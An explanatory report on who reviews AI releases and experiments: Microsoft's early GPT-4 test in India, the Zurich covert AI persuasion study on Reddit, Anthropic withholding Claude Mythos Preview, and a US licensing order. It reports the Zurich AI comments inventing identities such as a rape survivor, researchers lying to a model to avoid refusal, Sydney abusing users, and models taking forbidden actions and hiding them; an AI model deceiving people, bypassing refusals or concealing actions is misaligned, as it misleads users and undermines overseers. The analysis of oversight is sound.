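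A second episode came in the winter of 2022, when Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account. Helen Toner, another director, asked for the paperwork and reportedly found that the joint board had approved only one. Altman may have made an honest mistake, for instance if the other two were still under review. Even so, directors who took his word would have believed that a safety process was complete when it was not, and they had no routine way to check.

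Hagey also reported a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Altman allegedly told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's legal department had said the model did not need to go to the joint board. The company's top lawyer denied saying this. In thezvi's view, skipping the review was "not crazy", and the alleged lie was the real offence. But someone must decide whether a new version crosses the threshold for review, and if that decision falls to executives who want to ship the product, they can avoid a review without overruling the reviewers.

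The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned within days, after 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to resign. According to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (digidai, 2026), the board's complaints included "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company. Toner said in a May 2024 interview that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter, and that Altman had an innocuous-sounding explanation whenever they raised a concern (Fortune, 2024).

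Toner was a party to the dispute, and OpenAI's new leadership rejected her account, saying that a review led by the law firm WilmerHale had thoroughly examined these issues and that ChatGPT had started as a research project using a model that had been available for more than eight months. OpenAI never released a report of that review, thezvi notes, so outsiders cannot check whether the lawyers looked into the India test or the GPT-4 approvals.

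### Why the board could not stop the test

Microsoft ran Bing and already had the model, so it could start the test without the joint board's approval. That approval was a procedural requirement with no technical enforcement. To block the test, a reviewer would have had to control something Microsoft needed, such as the model itself.

Only OpenAI could enforce the agreement, and it had strong reasons not to, because Microsoft supplied much of its money and the supercomputers on which it developed its frontier models. A university researcher who runs a covered study without the ethics committee's approval breaks federal rules, whereas Microsoft broke, at most, a promise to a business partner. If Kokotajlo is right that the joint board let the wider launch proceed after learning of the test, Microsoft faced no consequences for the breach.

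The agreement may also have been vague about tests. Microsoft's paper refers to a model's "first release", and a product manager could sincerely regard a trial in one country as preparation for a release, so a rule meant to cover field trials has to mention them. During a trial, a model can insult or mislead people outside the company just as it could after an official launch.

There was also no one outside the two companies to object. Semafor reported that Microsoft did not at first disclose that it had tested the chatbot in India, and according to Madhyamam, the users did not know they were talking to GPT-4. Employees who knew had few options. In June 2024 posts collected by thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, Hilton wrote that an employee who sees an AI company break one of its commitments has "no one to turn to but the company itself". Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and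 skipping a voluntary review is not a crime.

Hilton, Kokotajlo and eleven other current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors, regulators and an independent body. Until such a channel existed, they wanted staff to be free to go public. Kokotajlo had been ready to give up shares worth about $1.7 million rather than sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, called the letter a serious error. He argued that its proposal would let safety staff reveal confidential information whenever they judged it right, and that product teams would then stop inviting them to sensitive meetings.

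Achiam's worry has less force here than it does for secrets about how to build something dangerous, where it is reasonable. An employee could have reported Microsoft's skipped review to a regulator while revealing little that a competitor could use, apart from GPT-4's existence. But in 2022 no regulator was responsible for receiving such a report. Microsoft came close to conceding this problem in its paper describing the joint board, which also supports government licensing of highly capable models. Licensing would have given an outsider the power to refuse permission.

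### Was the test harmless?

In Microsoft's defense, it ran a limited trial of a chatbot, and nobody is known to have been harmed beyond being insulted. Companies routinely try products on a small group first, and Microsoft lists gradual release among the safeguards for its Bing chatbot. After the public launch in February 2023, when the chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him, Kevin Scott said that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* argues against testing on the public and calls for systematic regulation.

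Scott was probably right that a laboratory would have missed some of this behaviour, but it had already appeared in India, and Gupta had described it on Microsoft's own forum more than two months before the launch. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, said after the launch that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Only after the trouble in the United States did Microsoft announce that very long conversations could confuse the model, and limit their length. What a company learns from a public trial can justify some risk, but Microsoft overlooked the most useful result of this one. Before the trial began, even a fairly lenient reviewer might have asked who would read users' complaints.

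This also weakens the claim that the test did no harm, since the people best placed to notice harm were not looking for it. I still think the direct damage was low. In *OpenAI #12*, thezvi suggests that text about Sydney entered the training data of later models and may have permanently affected all of them, which would be a larger harm. That is speculative, and the Indian test deserves little of the blame, because the front-page coverage in February 2023 must have produced far more text about Sydney than a few forum posts did.

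The better argument against Microsoft is that it put GPT-4 in front of the public before the joint review, which was partly meant to find out what a new model could do. Microsoft was therefore relying on a guess that GPT-4 could do nothing very dangerous. The guess was correct, but doing the same with a model that can break into computer networks could be disastrous.

### Who reviews Microsoft's models now

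The joint board's fate is unclear. In 2023 Microsoft expected the process "to evolve over time", and neither company appears to have announced that the board was disbanded. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group now makes recommendations on its releases. Microsoft's policy for frontier models is its *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026), which grew out of voluntary commitments that it and fifteen other AI developers made in May 2024 with government support. Under the framework, Microsoft tracks whether models are gaining capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale, and it assesses and reduces those risks. The framework is part of Microsoft's internal governance, so the company is again reviewing its own plans. A chatbot that merely abused its users, as Sydney did, would probably fall outside the risks the framework covers and go through ordinary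 product review.

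## The University of Zurich's covert AI experiment on Reddit users

A University of Zurich team sought ethics review before its experiment, whereas Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on the public before its joint board with OpenAI had approved the test. The university's ethics committee advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the rules of any platform they used. The researchers then spent four months posting AI-written arguments on Reddit without telling anyone there, and the committee had no power to stop them.

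### The experiment

The researchers chose r/changemyview, a forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who reconsider award the reply a "delta", which gave the team a measure of persuasion. The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* From November 2024 to March 2025, they randomly assigned new posts to three conditions and compared the results with those of human commenters.

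| Who wrote the reply | What the writer had to work with | Share earning a delta (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, generic | The post's title and text | 17% (12–23%) |
| AI, personalised | The post, plus the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model | 18% (13–25%) |
| AI, community-aligned | The post, plus extra training on earlier replies that had won deltas | 9% (5–14%) |
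| Forum members | Whatever they knew | 3% (2–3%) |

To personalise a reply, a model first read up to 100 of the Reddit user's earlier posts and comments. Language models wrote 16 draft replies to each post, and another model compared the drafts in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and one of the team's accounts posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

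The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. The gap is wide enough that some of it is probably real, but I would not rely on its size. The team replied to 1,061 posts and then dropped every post that had since been deleted, which left 478. It did not explain whether it had also dropped deleted posts from the human comparison. The human figure is also an average over everyone who replied, including people who wrote one quick sentence, while each AI reply was the best of 16. A delta shows that someone found an argument good that day, which may not mean a lasting change of mind.

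To personalise replies, the researchers profiled people's ethnicity and politics without permission, but this produced no measurable gain in persuasion. If the 478 posts were split evenly, the personalised replies earned about 29 deltas and the generic ones about 27, a difference that chance could easily produce.

No journal will review the study, because the team gave up on publishing it after the experiment became known. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) called it a shame that probably nobody would ever fully assess the result. Copies of the abstract still circulate, so its striking numbers remain public without the review that might have corrected them.

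### Invented people

Many of the replies included the life story of a person who did not exist. The forum's volunteer moderators, writing as the CMV Mod Team (2025) in *META*, listed some of these characters: a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. One comment was written in the first person as a man who said a 22-year-old woman had targeted him when he was 15.

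In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the AI's comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. In 43% of them, the AI claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession, an ethnic group or an experience of trauma. Nearly two-thirds appealed to personal experience, which a language model does not have.

The researchers also misled the model they used to profile users. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes their prompt, in which they told the model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. None of the users had agreed to this. The researchers most likely included the claim because a commercial model might otherwise have refused the task. Matt Hodgkinson of the Directory of Open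 Access Journals thought it ironic that they had needed to lie to the model, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*.

### The review

In 2024, the ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate, a spokeswoman told Ho (2025) of The Washington Post. One of the project's four studies would use chatbots in online forums, including Reddit's. The researchers later told the moderators that a single application could cover a group of studies even if the details of each were undecided. The committee may therefore have seen only an outline of the Reddit study.

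The ethics committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, the university told 404 Media. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI content and bots, so the researchers could not have run the experiment as they did if they had followed this advice.

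The university said that the committee's assessments are only recommendations and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. An American IRB has much more power than this committee. Swiss law requires approval from an ethics committee for research on disease and the human body, but not for a study of political argument.

According to the moderators, the ethics committee had assessed a plan to use arguments based on people's values, and the researchers later switched to personalised arguments and a specially trained model without going back to the committee. The profiling, the most intrusive part of the study, therefore had no ethics review. The abstract nevertheless stated that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the team gave the moderators an approval number. Most readers would take that to mean that a committee had examined the experiment as it was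 run and could have stopped it.

### After the disclosure

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after finishing the study, and offered to explain it to the forum's members. They admitted breaking the rule against AI comments and apologised, but argued that the subject was too important to leave unstudied. The moderators filed a complaint with the university, asking it to oppose publication, apologise publicly, review how the study had been approved and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future.

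The chair of the committee replied that the committee had investigated carefully and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The committee could not legally prevent publication and did not want to. It considered the study's insights important and its risks, including trauma, minimal.

On 26 April the moderators told the forum's members everything except the researchers' names. Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Within days the public reaction led the researchers to abandon publication, a step the committee had said it could not order. One of them told a Zurich colleague, Giovanni Spitale, that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

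The university promised that the committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. It also announced a detailed investigation of the incident and its own review process, but does not appear to have published the findings.

Lee said that Reddit had not known about the experiment. Jaidka and Ahmed count 34 accounts in it, and only 13 were still active when the moderators listed them, because Reddit had removed the others for breaking its terms. Reddit had apparently not realised that the accounts belonged together. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* asks why Reddit waited for the moderators to complain, although it had acted against individual accounts before then. By the researchers' account, no forum member ever suggested that AI had written the comments.

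### How good was the researchers' defence?

The researchers argued that the study carried little risk because people on this forum ask for counterarguments and a member of the team had read every comment before posting it. They also wrote that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, which is hard to accept. The Atlantic found one arguing that there was some merit in the theory that a controlled demolition brought down the World Trade Center, and the moderators found another blaming members of a religious group for hundreds of deaths. The team member who checked the comments evidently let through false testimony about rape, so either the checker missed it or the team did not regard it as harmful.

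Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, proposed a better test in a Horizons interview, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She said a study without consent should expose people only to the risks of daily life, and should address a worthwhile question that can't be answered any other way. Participants should learn the truth as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, much as someone studying pupils asks the school first. She thought the use of a fake trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk.

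Hurst admitted that she might not have foreseen that character if she had sat on the committee. Experiments of this kind are hard to review because the language model writes its comments during the study, whereas a reviewer can read a questionnaire before anyone answers it. A committee can address this fairly easily by asking for sample comments. Since 43% of the comments contained an invented identity, a random batch of ten would have had a more than 99% chance of including at least one such comment.

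It is less clear how much harm the study did. There is no public evidence that anyone suffered lasting distress, and the committee's judgement that the risk was minimal may be right for most people who received a reply. Damage to the forum is more plausible. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asking whether people would still trust that they were not arguing with bots. Nobody has measured that loss of trust. One reader replied that the trust was already misplaced, since anyone can post AI text on Reddit. That is a reason to warn people about bots, but the researchers could have done so without adding 34 fake accounts.

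The team's best argument was that secrecy was essential. Laboratory volunteers know they are being watched, unlike a propagandist's targets, and the team wrote that "an unaware setting was necessary" for a realistic test. Later experiments give this some support. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot persuades people less when they know beforehand that it will try to. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested conversations about conspiracy theories, the same kind of warning made no detectable difference, and beliefs fell by about 9 points on average even among people who had been warned.

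Other researchers have answered much of the Zurich team's question openly. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum, without experimenting on the forum's members. The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) paired volunteers with either an AI or a skilled human persuader. All participants gave informed consent, and review bodies at the Oxford Internet Institute and the UK AI Security Institute approved the work.

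Even if the Zurich team needed to hide that AI was writing the comments, it did not need to have the AI pose as a rape survivor. The invented identity added a second deception and spoiled the measurement, because users might have awarded a delta for a good argument or out of sympathy for someone who did not exist. The archive does not show which condition produced which comment, so outsiders cannot now separate the two effects.

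### The American rules, and why companies escape them

The Common Rule, the set of federal rules that IRBs apply, dates from 1991 and had its last major revision in 2017. It covers research that a federal agency conducts or funds, and many universities also apply it to their other research. It requires researchers to get the board's approval before they change a study, except to remove an immediate danger, so the Zurich team's switch to profiling would have violated the rule.

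An American review board can waive consent only under certain conditions, which universities reproduce in their own policies, as Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College does. The study must involve no more than minimal risk and be impracticable without the waiver. If it uses identifiable private information, it must need that information in identifiable form. The waiver must not harm the participants' rights or welfare, and the researchers must explain the study to them afterwards where appropriate.

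The Zurich study would probably have failed the first condition because of the fake counsellor and the fake victim. Whether it met the second, impracticability, is more arguable. The moderators said they would have refused permission, so the study was certainly impracticable with their knowledge. But if an expected refusal counted as impracticability, researchers could skip consent when people were most likely to object. A board with binding power could have stopped the study, but one that shared the Zurich committee's view of the risks might still have granted the waiver.

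A company that experiments on its own users usually does not need IRB review. It pays for the work itself, so the Common Rule does not apply unless federal money is involved. (Trials of drugs and medical devices have separate rules, regardless of who pays.) The Common Rule also defines research as work designed to contribute to general knowledge, and a company can describe a test on its users as product improvement instead.

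Facebook's emotional contagion study is the standard example. For one week in January 2012, the company changed what nearly 700,000 people saw in their news feeds, showing some of them fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones, to test whether this would alter the mood of what they wrote. The change affected their mood in writing very slightly. The users did not know they were in an experiment, and Facebook relied on their acceptance of its general terms as consent.

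Facebook's results appeared in a scientific journal in 2014, with co-authors who had worked on them at Cornell University. Cornell's IRB had decided that it did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. After an outcry, the journal published a note of concern that the study might not have followed the usual principles of consent, but accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule. A university team running the same experiment itself would have needed an IRB to waive consent.

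Casey Fiesler, who studies ethics and online communities at the University of Colorado, told The Atlantic that Facebook's experiment was minor compared with Zurich's, which felt far more personal to the people involved. She seems right about how each person was treated, but Facebook's experiment reached several hundred times as many people, and the public learned of it only because the company chose to publish. An AI company could make its chatbot slightly more flattering for ten million users, measure how long they stayed and tell nobody. In response to the Zurich experiment, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research called for both scientists and companies to be transparent about their experiments.

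### A covert experiment with recruited participants

Researchers can study hidden persuasion without entering someone else's community. The Common Rule exempts some low-risk behavioural studies from full review, and a study that deceives people can qualify if they agree beforehand to be misled about its purpose. Researchers can only ask for that agreement from people who know they are joining a study.

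*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reported a covert experiment on 3,160 participants. The researchers built a chatbot for people to use over eight weeks. For one group, it covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

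Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument.

This supports the Zurich team's complaint that artificial settings can mislead, but it undermines what the team inferred from its own results. The researchers had warned that malicious actors could use AI to sway public opinion. However, they ran their experiment on a forum where every poster had asked for an argument, so it was closer to the open conversation than to the hidden one. A high success rate among people who want to hear the other side is weak evidence of how AI would affect people who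 only wanted help with an email.

The hidden effect might be larger on other subjects, or for people who talk about politics more often. An effect of one percentage point could also decide a close election if a popular chatbot pushed all its users the same way. Only a company with such a chatbot could test that at full scale, and in the United States it usually wouldn't need an ethics committee's permission.

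## Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, from the public. It did not need anyone's permission to do so. It gave the model only to organisations that would use it to find and fix security flaws in software. Nine weeks later, it released a new model, Fable 5, to everyone.

### How Anthropic decides

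Anthropic's rules for catastrophic risks are in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary document that it first published in September 2023. Version 3.1 was in force when the company withheld Mythos Preview. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be current.

Both versions are built around a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of April 2026, the company's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. Afterwards they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group without shares in Anthropic whose main role is to choose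 some of the company's directors.

The policy therefore gives neither the board nor the trust a vote on an ordinary release, though a board can always overrule a chief executive. Both must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. But Anthropic itself judges whether its case depends on that argument, which is the same weakness as in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute at OpenAI.

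The process is shorter for a model that appears between Risk Reports. Staff analyse how the model changes the latest report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. Anthropic followed this procedure for Mythos Preview, according to its *System Card* (2026). Government bodies and private evaluators also tested the model before the announcement, but they only supplied evidence.

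### What Anthropic loosened

Anthropic originally promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, as its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarised. The promise did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 and now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research.

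Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay models that could dramatically speed up AI research. If it clearly leads, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own measures match theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race against one careless competitor, which is probably the most likely situation.

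| Version | In force from | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the unconditional promise; adds Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research; states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the trust demand outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
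| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the threshold for automated AI research; guarantees the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance; requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions |

Some people had relied on the old promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader recalled Anthropic employees insisting that the policy was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The research organisation GovAI sees some value in what replaced it, writing in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the reports let Anthropic signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed. Such a warning would be candid, but it would not make anyone much safer if the company went ahead anyway.

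Anthropic has also revised thresholds as its models approached them. The April policy set one threshold at "significantly" helping skilled teams to make new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that, under a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already passed this threshold, because they make such teams more productive in general. It rejected that reading and said it would probably revise the wording. Seven weeks later, version 3.3 of the policy changed the threshold to being able to replace scarce world-class experts. The new definition is more sensible because the old one could have covered general help with productivity, but Anthropic was rewriting a test that applies to its own models.

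The threshold for automated research has been harder to assess. A model reaches it if it could replace Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or if AI's contribution plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company split the trend. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the acceleration to human research, but conceded that it could not substantiate this publicly. It concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold.

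By November Anthropic had changed its position, announcing in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It still did not think that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. Days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that models from July were already past the company's early warning threshold. Under the policy, Anthropic should now strengthen its security, log all critical development work and submit its Risk Reports to outside review, but it does not have to stop development.

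### What Mythos Preview could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit is code that uses the flaw to make the program do what an attacker wants. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding vulnerabilities but could rarely exploit them. Mythos Preview could do both. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that this ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without help, and that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for it.

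| Anthropic's test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working exploits built from known flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 | 181 |
| Score for reproducing known flaws in open-source software, 1,507 tasks | 67% | 83% |
| Programs whose execution the model took over completely, from about 7,000 starting points | 0 | 10 |

The Firefox test was easier than a real attack. It used only the browser's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that normally confines it, and nearly every successful run relied on the same two flaws. When the testers removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. In separate work, it wrote a browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped the browser and operating system sandboxes.

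To search for unknown flaws, staff put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability, and let it experiment. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, they assigned each copy of the model a different file. Mythos Preview found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major browser. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that found it cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

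Even people with no formal security training could use Claude Mythos Preview to develop an exploit. Engineers at Anthropic without that training asked it one evening for a way to take control of a machine remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning.

Mythos Preview found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not turn it into a working exploit. Outside testers reported that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, which they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. The simulated network had weak security and no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could have broken into a well-defended network.

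### Why Anthropic withheld it

By 7 April, Anthropic had identified thousands of vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical in severity, and software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of all the vulnerabilities it had found. Anyone with access to the model could have searched for the unpatched ones. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's testers were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into components of an attack and combine them into a complete one.

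The RSP did not require Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, as the company states in a footnote to the system card. The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic had judged the catastrophic risks that the policy does cover to be low. In its account of the release decision, Anthropic does not name the people who made it.

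Anthropic's staff had been using the model for six weeks by then. The company had worried that an early version might damage its internal systems, so for the first time it set aside 24 hours, a short time given the risk, to check the model's behaviour before giving it to employees widely. The model passed, and staff got it on 24 February, the day the looser version of the RSP took effect. Anthropic later found oversights in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do. It also reported rare cases of its models taking clearly forbidden actions, and a few in which they seemed to hide what they had done.

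### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. The launch partners, listed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

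Partners could use the model only for defensive security work. Anthropic monitored their requests for signs of misuse but did not block any automatically, because a defender often needs to build an exploit to prove that a flaw matters. Human specialist contractors checked Anthropic's most serious findings before it reported them to a program's maintainers. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of 198 reports they reviewed.

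By 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Repairs were much slower. By the same day, according to figures from Anthropic's public dashboard quoted by the security website Openwall (2026), the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 (6%) that the projects had patched. This percentage excludes any fixes Apple or Microsoft made to their own products, so it understates the project's effect, but many open-source projects lack a large company's staff to make repairs.

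On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, subject to its conditions (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The announcement followed several weeks of work with its partners, software maintainers and the US government.

### The release in June

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Mythos 5, which was restricted like Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, the public version with added safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called Fable 5 the best model available to the public and noticed a step change in its capabilities.

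In April, Anthropic had outlined its plan for a public model. It would block requests with almost no innocent purpose, such as writing a computer worm, and many or most requests to develop exploits. Legitimate security researchers would lose some help as a result.

The software the delay was meant to protect had changed less. Anthropic allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details, so the limit for a flaw reported on 7 April was 20 August. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on day 63 of that period. Unless maintainers worked extraordinarily fast after 22 May, most of the open-source flaws it had reported were still unfixed. The case for releasing Fable 5 must therefore have rested mainly on its safeguards, and a good jailbreak could have undone much of the benefit of waiting. Three days after the launch, both models went offline under a US government order.

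### Was Anthropic right to wait?

The evidence for withholding Mythos Preview was far stronger than the evidence for withholding GPT-2. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi pointed out that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 out of a general fear about a model it did not yet understand, whereas Anthropic had working attacks. The delay also let the companies behind the most widely used software search their code for flaws first, which benefits people whose phone or browser gets a patch, even if they have never heard of Glasswing.

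Even so, nine weeks was a short time. Finding flaws was no longer the slow part of the work, and a longer head start for defenders would have helped mainly if more people had been available to fix them. Patches can also help attackers, because Mythos Preview could build exploits for publicly known flaws that many users had not yet patched. Each patch therefore put users who were slow to update at some risk once similar models reached the public.

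A second objection is that one company decided who would be protected first. Its launch partners included some of the world's richest companies, including Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic in AI. A regional hospital or a small foreign bank had to wait for its suppliers. Anthropic also held details of thousands of unpatched flaws, which, as thezvi noted, it could in theory have used. Choosing the makers of widely used software was a reasonable way to protect the most people. A public agency might well have picked a similar list, but a rejected applicant could have asked the agency to justify its choice.

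In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and complained that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. He is right that outsiders could check little in April. However, Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its undisclosed findings so that it could later prove it already had them, and the 97 patches show that at least those flaws were real. Schneier's point about finding flaws is also compatible with Anthropic's main claim, because Opus 4.6 had found the Firefox flaws used in the test and the big difference between the models was in exploiting them.

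The decision could be sincere even if it brought Anthropic good publicity. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reports that in October Amodei named the delay among the choices that showed Anthropic's commitment to safety. The blogger agrees that these choices were costly, but thinks that other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

### How soon rivals caught up

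If Schneier is right, Anthropic's rivals could already find flaws equally well in the spring. They were at most a few months behind in the ability to carry out attacks, since by August OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, had slowed the release of its Astra model because of the model's cyber capabilities.

In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. On that estimate, a Chinese company would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027.

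Amodei slowed Anthropic down again at the end of November. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. According to Mathur, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. No incident had prompted these changes. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

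The RSP probably did not require this delay either, since companies only months apart can hardly claim a clear lead. Under Anthropic's policy, Amodei and a member of his staff decide whether to release a model and whether to train it or use it inside the company. He now wants a law that would let regulators block any of these steps if the model is dangerous.

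## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invited AI developers to let the government test their most capable models before release, and that disclaimed any plan to license them. Ten days later, his Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours. No outsider had the power to stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-2 or Anthropic from launching Fable 5, but this time the government stepped in. It does not appear to have published its evidence or the standard it applied.

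### What the executive order asked for

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), 60 days to build classified tests of cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework with developers. The NSA's director would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer that joins the framework can ask whether a model it is working on is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who get it early. Under section 3(c), nothing in these provisions authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

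The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that some press reports wrongly described them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have a model to themselves. If the developer agreed, a model could stay with the government and a few companies indefinitely.

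Trump also did not specify what happens if the government's testers still have concerns on day 30. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says a developer could apparently release anyway, because participation is voluntary, but might face legal and financial consequences. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected that because he thought it would stifle innovation.

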